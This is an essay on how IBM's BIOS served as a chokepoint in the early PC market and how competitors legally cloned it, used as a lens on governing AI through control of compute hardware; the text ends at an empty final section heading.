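# The IBM BIOS and the control of AI hardware: whether a chokepoint survives legal copying

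## What it takes to govern through one component

In 1981 IBM, the dominant maker of business computers, released a personal computer built almost entirely from parts anyone could buy. Almost the only part IBM exclusively controlled was the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), a small program in the machine's permanent memory that starts the computer and gives other software standard ways to use the screen, keyboard and disks. To run the same software, a rival's computer needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's. Within about three years competitors had written legal equivalents, and IBM lost control of the market it had created.

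The BIOS was a chokepoint, a component that a product needs and that one party, or very few, can withhold. AI has several candidates for the same role, including accelerators, the chips designed for training and running AI models. A single firm supplies about 86 percent of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy. The United States uses export controls, rules that forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them, to keep the best of these chips from China. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces relationships among some 9,700 organisations and treats such dependence as a source of power, because the few suppliers of a scarce input can set the terms on which everyone else gets it. IBM was once such a supplier, and its experience raises the question of how long that power lasts when competitors may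 lawfully make a substitute, and how much of it remains afterwards.

"Governance" here means a company setting rules for the customers and other firms that depend on its product, or a state setting rules through a company or the products it sells.

### How withholding becomes a rule

Suppose an apartment building has one laundry room, and the landlord lends a key to every tenant who agrees not to run the machines after ten at night. The key is worth only a few dollars, but tenants keep the rule because the nearest laundromat is a bus ride away and the landlord can demand the key back. This only works if everyone can tell when a tenant has broken the rule, the landlord can hear the machines, and a tenant who loses the key can't get in. The bus ride also limits what the landlord can ask, because if he bans weekend washing too, some tenants will start taking the bus.

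Companies do the same thing with supplies and contracts. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece's revision of his 1986 paper, describes how this works in petrochemicals. A firm that licenses out a chemical process also supplies the catalyst the process needs. A licensee can analyse the catalyst, but its important properties come from its physical structure, and analysis does not show how to produce that structure. A licensee that breaks the contract can therefore lose its supply and may have to close the plant.

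Some companies can withhold only permission. Arm, a British firm, owns the instruction set (the list of commands a processor must carry out) on which Apple, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and many others build chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Who Owns the Machines* recounts that these firms all work under licences that Arm can revoke, and that in October 2024 Arm sent the chip designer Qualcomm a termination notice. Qualcomm won the dispute. It already knew how to design the chips, so Arm's leverage depended on the strength of its legal position, whereas a catalyst maker can simply stop shipping.

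States seldom make the components they want to govern through, so they give orders to the companies that do. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman give the standard account of when this works. They argue that networks of finance, communication and production tend to concentrate on a few hubs, partly because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of giving the order.

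Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could oblige SWIFT to hand over information and to exclude others. Although SWIFT is based in the European Union, the EU could do much less by itself. It had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it exercised control only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions. On the internet, US agencies gathered enormous amounts of data from American firms, but the United States had no institutions for making those firms shut other countries out.

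Relying on companies also creates an enforcement problem. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) places the proposal in the context of leaky controls and smuggling. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* makes a similar complaint about American-made chips in Russian weapons. When chips are smuggled, the state's rule fails even though nobody has copied the chip and the manufacturer remains its only source. An exclusive component is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of governance.

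### Interface and implementation

Whether a rival can copy a component depends on which part the rival has to reproduce. A component's interface is the set of requests it accepts and the results it must return. Its implementation is the code or circuitry that produces those results. To put a letter on the screen, for example, a PC program passes the BIOS a request in a fixed form. The form of the request and the required result belong to the interface, and the instructions that display the letter are the implementation. A competitor has to match the interface exactly or existing programs will fail, but it can write its own instructions.

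The landlord's lock works similarly. It fixes the pattern of cuts that a key must have, and any locksmith can supply the metal.

Arm owns the interface its customers build to, so two companies that design entirely different circuits to implement the same Arm instruction set both need its licence. A firm that controls only its own implementation cannot require a licence from a rival who builds another. Control through a single component therefore depends heavily on whether the law lets competitors reuse its interface without permission.

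Knowing the interface does not always help much in copying a component, however. A good description of the required behaviour takes a competent programmer most of the way to writing a small program, but some physical goods are harder to make than to describe. The petrochemical licensee, for example, knows what the catalyst must do and still cannot make it.

### What keeps a component exclusive

The most obvious protections are legal ones, such as patents, copyright, and contracts that restrict use. Teece thought they were weaker than they look. Competitors can often "invent around" a patent at modest cost, and patents are especially poor at protecting manufacturing processes. Merck patented the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, but with some drugs of that period, a rival could change one molecule to make a similar substance that the patent did not cover.

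A company may instead rely on secrecy. Teece points out that this works only if the company can sell the product and still hide the technology behind it, as the makers of Coca-Cola do with their syrup. The BIOS was a poor candidate for secrecy because every IBM PC was sold with a chip containing the code.

Manufacturing know-how and capacity are harder to take elsewhere. Much of the knowledge is tacit, passed on by demonstration rather than in writing, and a factory takes years to build even for those who have the knowledge. An input's price is a poor guide to its importance. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that a cheap chemical can hold up chip production if it must be extremely pure and customers need a long time to qualify a new supplier. He measures a chokepoint's strength by switching costs,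 inventories and the time needed to add capacity, as well as by market share. Whatever the market shares are, a buyer with two years of stock is in little danger if a supplier can expand within one year.

Another factor is the installed base, meaning the machines, programs and skills that people have already built around a product. It creates switching costs, which are the money, time and risk a user must accept to move to a substitute. Farrell and Newman stress that a challenger to an established network must not only offer a better service but also persuade many users to move together.

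Unlike the other protections, the installed base ties users to an interface, and it ties them to a supplier only while that supplier is the interface's sole source. Someone who owned programs for the IBM PC needed a machine that ran them. Once other companies could sell such a machine, owning those programs became a reason to buy from those companies.

### How exclusivity ends

A rival may copy the component faster than its owner can enforce a legal right to it, in which case the right is worth money but gives little control. EMI, a British electronics and music company, introduced the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, into the United States in 1973. Competitors took the machine apart and reproduced its essential features. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Courts later upheld some of its patent claims, which brought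 in royalties but did not restore its position.

A rival may also find a way to do the same job without the component, or with less of it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure. Germany worked on wireless rather than trying to match Britain's undersea telegraph cables. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar response to AI chip controls, in which buyers who cannot get high-end chips look for ways to use larger quantities of lower-grade ones. Such substitutes usually perform worse or cost more, but that may not matter to a buyer who has no other choice.

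The most expensive course is to build a separate ecosystem, with its own suppliers, standards and users, that doesn't need the component. SWIFT began this way. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a private messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and American competitors feared depending on it, so they built SWIFT, which opened in 1973 and sent its first message in 1977. SWIFT itself became a much larger chokepoint than the one they had feared.

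Farrell and Newman expect the use of a chokepoint to encourage all of this. States and firms stay in a network while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each exclusion leads others to expect greater drawbacks for themselves. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE out of global supply chains, the Chinese government seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips altogether. The effect may be slow, since they also argue that established networks resist change in the short to medium term. A government may be able to use a chokepoint for years while slowly destroying it.

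### Profit and control

In 1986, Teece addressed the related question of who profits from an innovation. He argued that this depends on how easily others can imitate it and who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a product needs to succeed, such as factories, distribution, servicing and compatible software. An innovator whose product is hard to imitate has time to acquire these assets or can hire them, but when imitation is easy, profit tends to go to whoever already owns the assets that are specialised to the product and difficult to obtain. EMI's scanner, for example, needed trained support staff and a sales force that hospitals trusted, both of which General Electric had.

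Teece applies this to the IBM PC. He calls the writing of the BIOS "a relatively straightforward programming exercise" and attributes the machine's success to IBM's reputation, its access to shops and the software that other firms wrote for it. In the mid-1980s, he also thought that IBM's return must have been attractive despite competitors' compatible machines (clones).

He may well have been right about the return, but a good return does not guarantee control. Complementary assets can keep a company profitable in a market it shares with imitators. Its power to impose rules on customers is more fragile, because a customer who dislikes a rule needs only one other supplier with enough stock.

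### Why computing power looks governable

The best-known argument that AI has a chokepoint worth using concerns computing power, or "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four properties that make it governable. They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
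|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

AI chips are detectable when many are installed together. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, 20,000 Nvidia H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the building does not reveal what the computers inside are doing.

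Excludability means that a chip's owner can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can unplug it. No one can cut off access to a published algorithm this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Quantifiability lets a regulator write a rule in numbers, since chips can be counted and their speed, memory and bandwidth can be measured. Supply chain concentration means that a few companies dominate the critical steps and newcomers need a long time to catch up.

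Of the four properties, only excludability and concentration concern the power to withhold the component. The other two concern whether anyone can state the rule precisely and notice a breach, and a component could be strong on one pair and weak on the other. The ratings are judgements made in early 2024. Sastry and colleagues say the supply chain could change, and they list evasion and decoupling among the risks of using it for governance.

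One way control through compute is already measurably eroding is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), quoting Sastry and colleagues, describes compute as becoming "somewhat less governable" each year. *Beyond Training* (2026) puts the fall in computing needed at roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding tests. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, the level at which the EU's AI Act applies extra duties, would take about a ninth as much after two years and an eighty-first after four. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same ability must keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction brings in smaller installations that are harder to detect.

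This weakens fixed thresholds more than it weakens the chokepoint as a whole. The amount of computing that developers put into leading models has also been doubling about every six months, according to Sastry and colleagues, so a developer who wants to compete with the leaders still needs a great many chips. Withholding chips can keep a rival from the newest abilities long after it has stopped keeping the rival from older ones.

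### Four questions for any chokepoint

How much governing a component can support, and for how long, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who can withhold it? The answer should include the company that supplies the component and any state with both jurisdiction over that company and the institutions to use it. Where there are several suppliers, they have to act together.
2. What can a copyist legally reproduce? The law may leave an interface open to everyone while protecting the code or circuitry behind it, or it may let an owner charge for the interface as well.
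3. What does copying cost, in money and in time? The relevant cost includes persuading customers to trust the substitute. A few programmers can write a small program in months, whereas the machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.
4. What control remains afterwards? An owner may keep its profits and lose the power to refuse anyone, and a state may still be able to watch a trade that it can no longer stop.

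## Why the BIOS was the only part of the PC that IBM kept to itself

The first PC's BIOS took up 8 kilobytes of read-only memory (ROM). A reconstruction of its source code at PCjs Machines, a site devoted to early PCs, is 5,940 lines long. IBM wrote the BIOS itself because no supplier sold control code for a circuit board that did not exist yet.

### What the BIOS did

When the user switched the PC on, the processor began running instructions at a fixed address, where IBM had placed the BIOS. The BIOS first tested the memory and other circuits. David Bradley (1990), who joined the design team to write the control code, recalled in *Byte* that the tests annoyed some users by slowing startup. The team kept the tests because it would rather find a hardware fault at startup than let it damage someone's data later.

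The BIOS then read a short program from the floppy disk and ran it, and that program loaded the rest of the operating system. If there was no disk, the BIOS started a version of the BASIC programming language that was also stored in ROM.

After start-up, other programs could still use the BIOS. Each BIOS service had a number, and a program called it with a software interrupt, an instruction that makes the processor pause the program, run the routine listed under that number and then return (IBM's *Technical Reference*, 1981, a manual for programmers and engineers). In hexadecimal (base 16), interrupt 10 handled the screen, 13 the floppy disk, 16 the keyboard and 17 the printer.

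Suppose a word processor had to print the letter A.

1. The program put the code for A in one of the processor's registers, which are small storage slots inside the chip. In another register it put a number meaning "print a character", since the printer service had other functions too.
2. It executed interrupt 17.
3. The processor looked up entry 17 in a table at the bottom of memory. The BIOS had filled in this table at start-up, and the entry held the address of its printer routine.
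4. The routine put the code on the data lines of the printer adapter, waited for the printer's busy signal to clear, and pulsed another line as the cue to read the character.
5. The routine left a status code in a register, and the word processor carried on.

A word processor could print through interrupt 17 without depending on the printer routine's address or the adapter's design. IBM wanted this separation so that it could add or change hardware without breaking existing programs, but the separation also helped anyone who wanted to copy the machine. A rival could put its own printer routine at any address, and programs that relied on interrupt 17 would still print.

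On many similar computers, programs jumped to known addresses in the ROM, so anyone copying the ROM would have had to put every routine at the same address. OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC, 41 Years Ago* (2021) traces IBM's use of interrupts to the Datamaster, an earlier IBM office computer whose memory system made direct calls impractical.

### Where the other parts came from

The PC's designers had become familiar with Intel's chips while working on the Datamaster. Bradley says they wanted a processor that could address more than 64 kilobytes of memory, was already in production, and already had software. Intel's 8086 and 8088 both qualified. The designers chose the 8088 because it moved data eight bits at a time, which allowed them to use cheaper memory and supporting circuitry. Other manufacturers could order the same chip.

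| Part | Where IBM got it | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel (8088) | Buy it from Intel |
| Memory chips | Outside suppliers | Buy them from any of several makers |
| Floppy drives | Outside suppliers | Buy them |
| Display adapters | IBM's design, around a Motorola chip | Buy the chip and follow the published circuit |
| Expansion slots | IBM's design, adapted from the Datamaster | Follow the published pin diagram |
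| BASIC | Microsoft | License a version from Microsoft |
| Operating system | Microsoft | License MS-DOS from Microsoft |
| BIOS | IBM's own programmers | Write another one |

Memory would have been especially hard for IBM to control, because 16 companies were producing the relevant type of chip by mid-1979 (Langlois 2007, *Organizing the Electronic Century*).

Besides the BIOS, IBM designed the PC's expansion slots and display adapters, but it published the circuits for those, and the chips in them were for sale.

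IBM first wanted the PC's operating system to be CP/M, which was popular on business microcomputers and belonged to Digital Research. Accounts of why the deal failed conflict. *The IBM PC, Part 2* compares the recollections of IBM's Jack Sams and Digital Research's Gary Kildall, who disagreed about whether Kildall had attended the companies' August 1980 meeting. OS/2 Museum's explanation is that a version of CP/M for Intel's newer processors did not exist yet and IBM would not wait for one.

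Microsoft, which already supplied IBM with BASIC, found a substitute for CP/M at Seattle Computer Products, a small hardware company. Tim Paterson had written an imitation of CP/M there called QDOS, for "quick and dirty operating system". According to *The IBM PC, Part 3* (2012), the company had a version ready to sell, renamed 86-DOS, only at the end of 1980, when Microsoft was already relying on it for its IBM work. Microsoft bought 86-DOS cheaply and licensed it to IBM, which sold it as PC DOS.

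IBM's agreement let Microsoft sell its own version of the PC's operating system, MS-DOS, for other companies' computers. Microsoft was willing to license it to any manufacturer, so a rival could get almost the same system as IBM from IBM's own supplier.

IBM's sales forecast may help explain why it accepted a non-exclusive licence. Bradley remembers an estimate of about 250,000 machines over five years, and IBM later sold nearly that many in some months. An exclusive licence would have looked much less valuable in 1980 than it does in hindsight.

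### Why IBM chose an open design

IBM knew how to build a computer from interchangeable parts without letting others supply them. Its System/360 mainframes, launched in 1964, let customers combine different processors, disk drives and other units, but Langlois describes the system as mostly closed and proprietary.

Openness was more common in personal computers. The Apple II also had expansion slots and published circuit diagrams, according to the history series that includes *The IBM PC, Part 2*, and many CP/M machines shared a common design for their expansion cards. IBM was following the practices of the market it was entering when it published its specifications.

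*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) explains why IBM was willing to do this. In the late 1970s its corporate customers began buying personal computers. A new standard for business machines was still possible, but Apple and others were preparing theirs, and if it waited too long, even IBM might be unable to displace them. Senior management therefore gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to produce a design. Some observers thought the decisions would have taken two or three years under IBM's normal engineering process. The deadline favoured parts that were already on sale and had proved reliable.

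Management also made the group an independent business unit that reported directly to the chief executive. Many managers had learned from the IBM 4300, a smaller computer built to compete with minicomputers. The mainframe division had insisted that the 4300 conform to some of the division's existing technology. The resulting machine was only partly compatible with IBM's mainframes and cost more than its competitors, and customers largely rejected it.

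To protect the PC from similar compromises, the chief executive said that any manager who objected to the project would have to travel to headquarters immediately, perhaps the next day, to defend the objection. No one raised an objection in the following year. The group could turn down IBM's own component divisions when outsiders were cheaper or faster, and it made enemies when it did.

IBM also published the specifications to reassure the outside firms it needed to write programs and build expansion cards. Some were wary because IBM had a reputation for closed systems and for exploiting outsiders' inventions. The owner of CP/M feared that dealing with IBM would mean giving away proprietary knowledge, and the head of the company behind WordStar, the leading word processor, wanted to set his own standard for business programs. IBM failed to sign up either, but releasing technical details helped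 to reduce the mistrust.

Bresnahan and colleagues argue that an open design was essential to IBM's entry into the PC market, though critics have often called it a blunder to buy the processor and operating system from outsiders. They attribute IBM's later decline in PCs partly to fierce competition and partly to conflicts with its mainframe business. Their argument is persuasive as an account of how IBM entered the market so quickly, but it also means that IBM gave up most of what it might later have withheld from competitors in order to move that fast.

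Langlois cites Carliss Baldwin's argument that IBM could have created more value from the System/360 by opening the design while keeping control of its key bottlenecks. IBM came close to doing this with the PC, but the bottleneck it kept was the BIOS, an 8-kilobyte program. Nothing in Bradley's account suggests that the team chose the BIOS to control competitors.

### Why IBM printed its own code

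Anyone could read the BIOS out of the chip, but no one needed to, because IBM published its complete source code, with the programmers' comments, in an appendix to the *Technical Reference*. Another appendix contained the machine's circuit diagrams.

Bradley says the team decided from the beginning to publish all the hardware and software interfaces, because even IBM could not develop everything a successful personal computer needed. Outside developers were to have as much information as IBM's own engineers. That explains why IBM described the interfaces, but it could have done so without printing the source code. According to OS/2 Museum, IBM printed the code because it had no time for technical writers to prepare its usual documentation, and printing the existing code and diagrams was quick.

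A rival could learn almost every technical detail from the listing, including which registers each request used, what came back and how the BIOS handled each chip. But the rival had no permission to use the code. The manual carried IBM's copyright notice, and a court later confirmed, in a case between Apple and the computer maker Franklin, that copyright protects programs of this kind.

The listing also created a risk for honest competitors. A programmer who had studied it might copy parts of it unintentionally, or be unable to prove that they hadn't. This is one reason to have the substitute written by people who have never seen the original.

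### BASIC, patents and the 1956 decree

The PC's 40 kilobytes of ROM held both the BIOS and Microsoft's BASIC, which filled 32 of them. The more capable versions of BASIC that IBM supplied on disk relied on the one in ROM, so a compatible BIOS was not enough to run them on another company's machine. This made BASIC a second obstacle for anyone copying the PC, but IBM could not keep BASIC from its rivals, because Microsoft, the leading supplier of BASIC to computer makers, could license them a version.

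Patents are a more serious exception. Press reports in 1982 suggested that IBM had no special patents on the PC, but IBM later demanded patent royalties from makers of compatible machines. It therefore had legal rights beyond its copyright in the BIOS. But a machine that infringed a patent, unlike one that lacked a BIOS, would still start up and run programs, so IBM had to find the infringement and pursue the machine's maker, much as EMI had to do with its scanner.

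IBM's 1956 antitrust settlement did not oblige it to license new inventions in the PC. The decree, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), required IBM to license its computer patents to anyone who applied, usually for a reasonable royalty. It covered only patents and applications that IBM held on 1 January 1956 or during the next five years. US patents then lasted 17 years from grant, so nearly all of these had expired by the time the PC appeared.

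Other parts of the decree lasted much longer. A notice in the Federal Register (1996) confirms that the decree applied to computers as well as to the punched-card machines of the 1950s. According to IBM's *Federal court order terminates portion of 1956 consent decree* (1996), a judge ended it that January for all IBM products except two families of larger computers, so it covered PCs until then.

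The surviving terms limited the rules IBM could make for its customers. IBM could not require buyers of a standard machine to disclose its purpose. It could not forbid customers to experiment with a machine, alter it or attach other equipment to it, although it could use its leases to guard against changes that would make maintenance substantially more expensive. It also had to supply operating manuals on request, but this did not oblige it to print source code. Even if nobody had been able to copy the BIOS, IBM could not lawfully have used it to monitor what buyers did with their computers or to ban other companies' expansion cards.

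### Programs that bypassed the BIOS

Bradley and his colleagues meant programs to reach the hardware through the BIOS, but many programmers bypassed it because it was slow. Its text routines handled one character at a time and, with the colour display adapter, also had to wait for a brief gap in the drawing of the screen. Bradley explains that in 80-column text mode the adapter read its own memory so heavily that a program writing there directly would fill the screen with "snow".

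Writing directly to display memory could be 5 to 20 times faster than making system calls. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 used tricks specific to the PC's hardware and soon outsold the earlier program Context MBA. Context MBA had more features and was easy to adapt to other computers, but it ran too slowly.

Programs bypassed the BIOS for functions it lacked as well as for speed. Some copy-protected disks contained deliberately irregular patterns that a program could detect only by operating the disk controller directly. The serial port, which connected the PC to modems and other devices, could send and receive data while a program did other work. The BIOS routines did not use this ability, but IBM's own Advanced BASIC bypassed them to do so. The *Technical Reference* gave outside programmers the addresses and control codes they needed to do the same.

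As a result, a rival had to match much more than the list of BIOS interrupts. Its display memory had to be at the same addresses as IBM's, and its chips had to respond to the same commands in the same way. Several manufacturers learned this after building machines that ran MS-DOS on different hardware. Tandy advertised its Tandy 2000, introduced in 1983, as faster than the IBM PC and with more storage, but admitted in 1984 that many PC DOS programs would not run on it.

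Programs that accessed the hardware directly made the PC more laborious to copy, but they didn't give IBM much more control, because a rival could buy the same chips and follow the published diagrams. Direct access also undid part of what IBM had wanted from the BIOS, since a program that depended on a particular chip could fail when IBM changed that chip. IBM's PCjr, a home computer launched in 1983, was not fully compatible with the PC. It sold poorly for several reasons, including its price and a much-ridiculed keyboard, but Bresnahan and colleagues say both IBM and its competitors learned from it how much compatibility mattered.

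## How competitors copied the BIOS and what it did to the market

Rumours of machines that could run IBM's software began almost as soon as the PC went on sale. A year after the PC's launch, the trade weekly *InfoWorld* reported an industry guess that there were 60 or more. Most were only partly compatible. Some makers copied IBM's BIOS code, others wrote their own, and from 1984 they could buy a substitute from Phoenix, a small software company.

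In Thomsen's *IBM PC*, a 2021 interview, IBM engineer David Bradley recalled that he had not expected clones at all and that using the BIOS as protection was an afterthought. *The Man Who Beat IBM* (Edwards, 2025) instead reports that Don Estridge, the head of the PC project, felt safe with an open design partly because IBM owned the BIOS. Both accounts could be true, since Bradley says he had no part in strategy. He also thinks IBM's published manual saved a competitor only about two months.

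### Makers accused of taking IBM's code

Eagle Computer released a compatible machine less than a year after IBM's, and IBM sued it for copying the BIOS. The Computer History Museum's *Eagle personal computer* reports that Eagle stopped production and wrote a replacement BIOS under the settlement. *Eagle Computer*, a history of the company, dates the suit to February 1984 and reports that the two sides settled immediately. By then Eagle's machine had been on sale for at least a year and a half.

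IBM also sued Corona Data Systems, which settled, and made a third company, Handwell, stop using the disputed code. These disputes peaked within months of the Franklin copyright ruling of August 1983. An engineer who later worked on PC patent disputes in Brazil remembers IBM suing three manufacturers there in early 1984 and dropping the cases after each made fairly trivial changes to its code.

The settlements removed IBM's code from its competitors' machines, but the competitors could sell the machines again with different code. After its dispute, Eagle had its own BIOS and was in a better position to compete with IBM than before.

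*Apple prevails over Franklin, August 30, 1983* offers another explanation for the settlements, which is that makers such as Eagle had reverse-engineered the BIOS properly and could point to visible differences in their code. This is hard to reconcile with the museum's account, because a company with clean code would have had little reason to halt its production line and rewrite the program.

### Makers that wrote their own

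Columbia Data Products released the first more or less fully compatible machine in June 1982, ten months after the IBM PC. The Computer History Museum credits the company with a clean-room BIOS, written by engineers who had not looked at IBM's code. But Bradley told Thomsen that IBM's engineers were appalled when Columbia, Eagle and others appeared, because the machines were copies "wire for wire, line for line".

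Bradley was speaking forty years later about several companies, and "wire for wire" describes the circuits, which IBM had published. In *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, Kneale (1985) names Eagle and Corona as companies IBM had sued and discusses Columbia's troubles without mentioning a suit. This omission favours the museum's version, though IBM might have had other reasons for not suing Columbia.

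Compaq is the better-documented case. Three former Texas Instruments managers founded it, and one of their first investors warned them to take nothing from their old employer except what was in their heads. In January 1982 one of the founders, Rod Canion, thought of building a portable computer that would run the IBM PC's software. Compaq announced the machine that November and shipped it in March 1983, so the whole project, including the hardware, took about 14 months.

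Compaq reportedly spent $1 million reproducing the BIOS without looking at IBM's code. The figure appears in Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026) and elsewhere without a source, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The other program in IBM's permanent memory was Microsoft's BASIC, which Compaq replaced with a version that ran entirely from disk. Compaq sold 53,000 computers in its first year and took in $111 million. If the $1 million figure is right, the BIOS cost Compaq about $19 for each machine it sold that year.

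### How Phoenix wrote a BIOS it could defend

Phoenix had been selling programming tools and adapted versions of the 86-DOS operating system. It decided to write a compatible BIOS and license it to any manufacturer, so a successful copyright suit would hurt its customers as well as itself. As motd.co's *Phoenix Technologies* (2013) explains, two good programs that do the same low-level job will look somewhat alike. There are a limited number of sensible ways to send a character to a printer chip. Even with careful programming, Phoenix could not promise that no line of its BIOS would match IBM's, so it had to be able to prove where each line came from.

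It divided the work as follows.

1. One group of engineers read the BIOS listing in IBM's manual and wrote a specification. This covered what each service had to do, where programs would enter the code, and the contents of tables that programs relied on.
2. Phoenix gave the specification to a programmer who had never seen the listing. His experience was with the TMS9900, a Texas Instruments processor, and not with the Intel chips in the PC.
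3. He wrote the new BIOS from the specification alone, and other people tested it.
4. Phoenix kept a record of everything that passed between the two sides.

For example, programs reached the printer service through interrupt 17. The specification could include which register would hold the character, which would hold the number for "print", and which status code to return if the printer stayed busy. It could not include IBM's code, so the programmer had to decide how to check the printer and how long to keep trying.

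Accounts differ on whether one programmer or several wrote the code. A former Phoenix employee turned the job down because he had already worked on the company's earlier BIOS code. He remembered several TMS9900 programmers and had heard that their code looked suitably odd. Choosing TMS9900 programmers made sense because a programmer who knew the PC's processor might well have read IBM's manual already.

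motd.co concludes that nothing in the Phoenix BIOS could have come from IBM's code, however closely the two matched. That is slightly too strong. The specification itself came from people who had read the listing, and if they had described IBM's routines step by step, the programmer could have reproduced IBM's choices without ever seeing them. The record mattered for this reason, because it let Phoenix show a court exactly what he had been told.

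Phoenix launched its BIOS in May 1984 and charged manufacturers $290,000 for a licence. It also bought a $2 million insurance policy from The Hartford to cover copyright suits. The former employee thought the legal precautions mattered most, because customers would have hesitated to buy without them.

### No court approved the copies

In a popular version of this history, IBM sued over the copying and lost. Hackaday says the defendant was Phoenix, which won because it could document its method. This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones* says the defendant was Compaq and that the court dismissed the suit. Neither account names a court, a date or a case.

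Reporting from the time, however, suggests that IBM had neither won nor lost a case over the Phoenix BIOS by April 1985. Kneale wrote that month, almost a year after Phoenix's launch, that Phoenix's insurance protected against a threat of litigation, and he mentioned only the suits against Eagle and Corona, both settled. A win or loss for IBM over the Phoenix BIOS would have been central to his article, because 15 manufacturers had just agreed to buy the next version.

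The name may have caused some of the confusion. Tech Monitor reported that Phoenix International fought IBM on two continents before settling, but that company was a small dealer in remanufactured computer memory.

Tech Monitor reported that IBM won a permanent injunction in Europe barring Bit Computers of Rome from infringing IBM's copyright in its PC BIOS code. The order did not settle whether an independently written substitute was lawful.

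This does not prove that IBM never filed a complaint against Compaq or Phoenix, but anyone who relies on a ruling should be able to name it. On the available evidence, the copies survived because IBM did not challenge them in court, or at least never pursued a challenge to judgment. Manufacturers therefore bought the Phoenix BIOS under some legal uncertainty, which the written record and the insurance policy reduced enough for them to accept. Other companies' cases established the general rules on copying interfaces.

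### The patents that IBM chose to license

A clean room protects against a charge of copying but not against a patent claim, because a patent covers an invention even when someone else arrives at it independently. Bradley told Thomsen that about 11 patents covered much of the PC and gave IBM far stronger protection than the BIOS did. Two of the patents were Bradley's own, including one for a way of displaying text characters in graphics mode.

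IBM charged competitors to use the patents but does not seem to have used them to shut competitors out. Until the mid-1980s it licensed them cheaply to almost anyone, often in exchange for the right to use the other company's patents. Clone makers seldom had patents to exchange, so IBM raised its fees. Compaq had a few and negotiated a lower fee. Bradley believes IBM tried to charge a company with none, such as Columbia, about what it would have spent designing its own machine. The fees became a substantial source of nearly pure profit.

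If IBM had refused to license its patents, it might have slowed the clones much more than the BIOS did, although competitors would have looked for ways around the patents and some might have challenged them. Bradley, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, suspects that IBM was willing to license because of its long antitrust troubles over mainframes. The patents raised competitors' costs but did not drive them out of business.

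### Testing whether a clone was close enough

Buyers could not tell by looking whether a BIOS was a good copy, so they tried their programs on the computer. By 1984 reviewers had settled on two tests, the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft's *Flight Simulator*. Manufacturers designed machines specifically to run these programs and advertised that they could.

These tests were demanding because programs that bypassed the BIOS exposed differences in the circuits as well as the code. While developing the Portable, Compaq's engineers found that *Flight Simulator* would not run on it. The program's author, Bruce Artwick, attributed this to a bug in one of Intel's chips, and Compaq had to reproduce the IBM PC's behaviour, including the bug.

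In May 1983 the research firm Future Computing ranked compatibles by whether they could run the best-selling PC programs, accept IBM's expansion cards and exchange disks with an IBM PC. Columbia Data Products and Compaq ranked highest, followed by Corona and then Eagle. In January 1984 Columbia University reported that its file-transfer program Kermit ran unchanged on the Compaq and Columbia Data Products machines but not on Eagle's. Corona and Eagle, which IBM sued for taking its BIOS code, thus made less compatible computers than Compaq and Columbia Data Products, which reportedly wrote their own. Copying IBM's code evidently did less for compatibility than careful work on the whole machine.

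Many manufacturers had reason to avoid such tests. When *PC Magazine* asked 31 companies that claimed compatibility to send machines for review in April 1984, 14 declined. Two years later, *Compute!* magazine judged clones to be about 99 percent compatible.

Even a large company struggled to sell a computer that was only partly compatible with the IBM PC. Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading maker of minicomputers, spent $900 million on three personal computer projects, according to *The IBM PC, Part 2*. The Rainbow, the one closest to the IBM PC, used the same Intel processor and could run MS-DOS, but not most existing PC software. Digital sold 23,000 Rainbows in 1983, fewer than half as many computers as Compaq, a new company with one product, sold in its first year.

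IBM was under the same pressure. When Bradley's team tried existing programs on the PC XT, the 1983 model with a hard disk, some failed because they jumped to fixed addresses inside the old BIOS instead of using interrupts. The team rearranged the new BIOS to keep those addresses working. One engineer labelled an added instruction an "unnatural act for compatibility" in a comment that was printed in the XT's manual. IBM still owned the BIOS, but the need to keep customers' programs working now limited how much IBM could change it.

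### Prices and market shares

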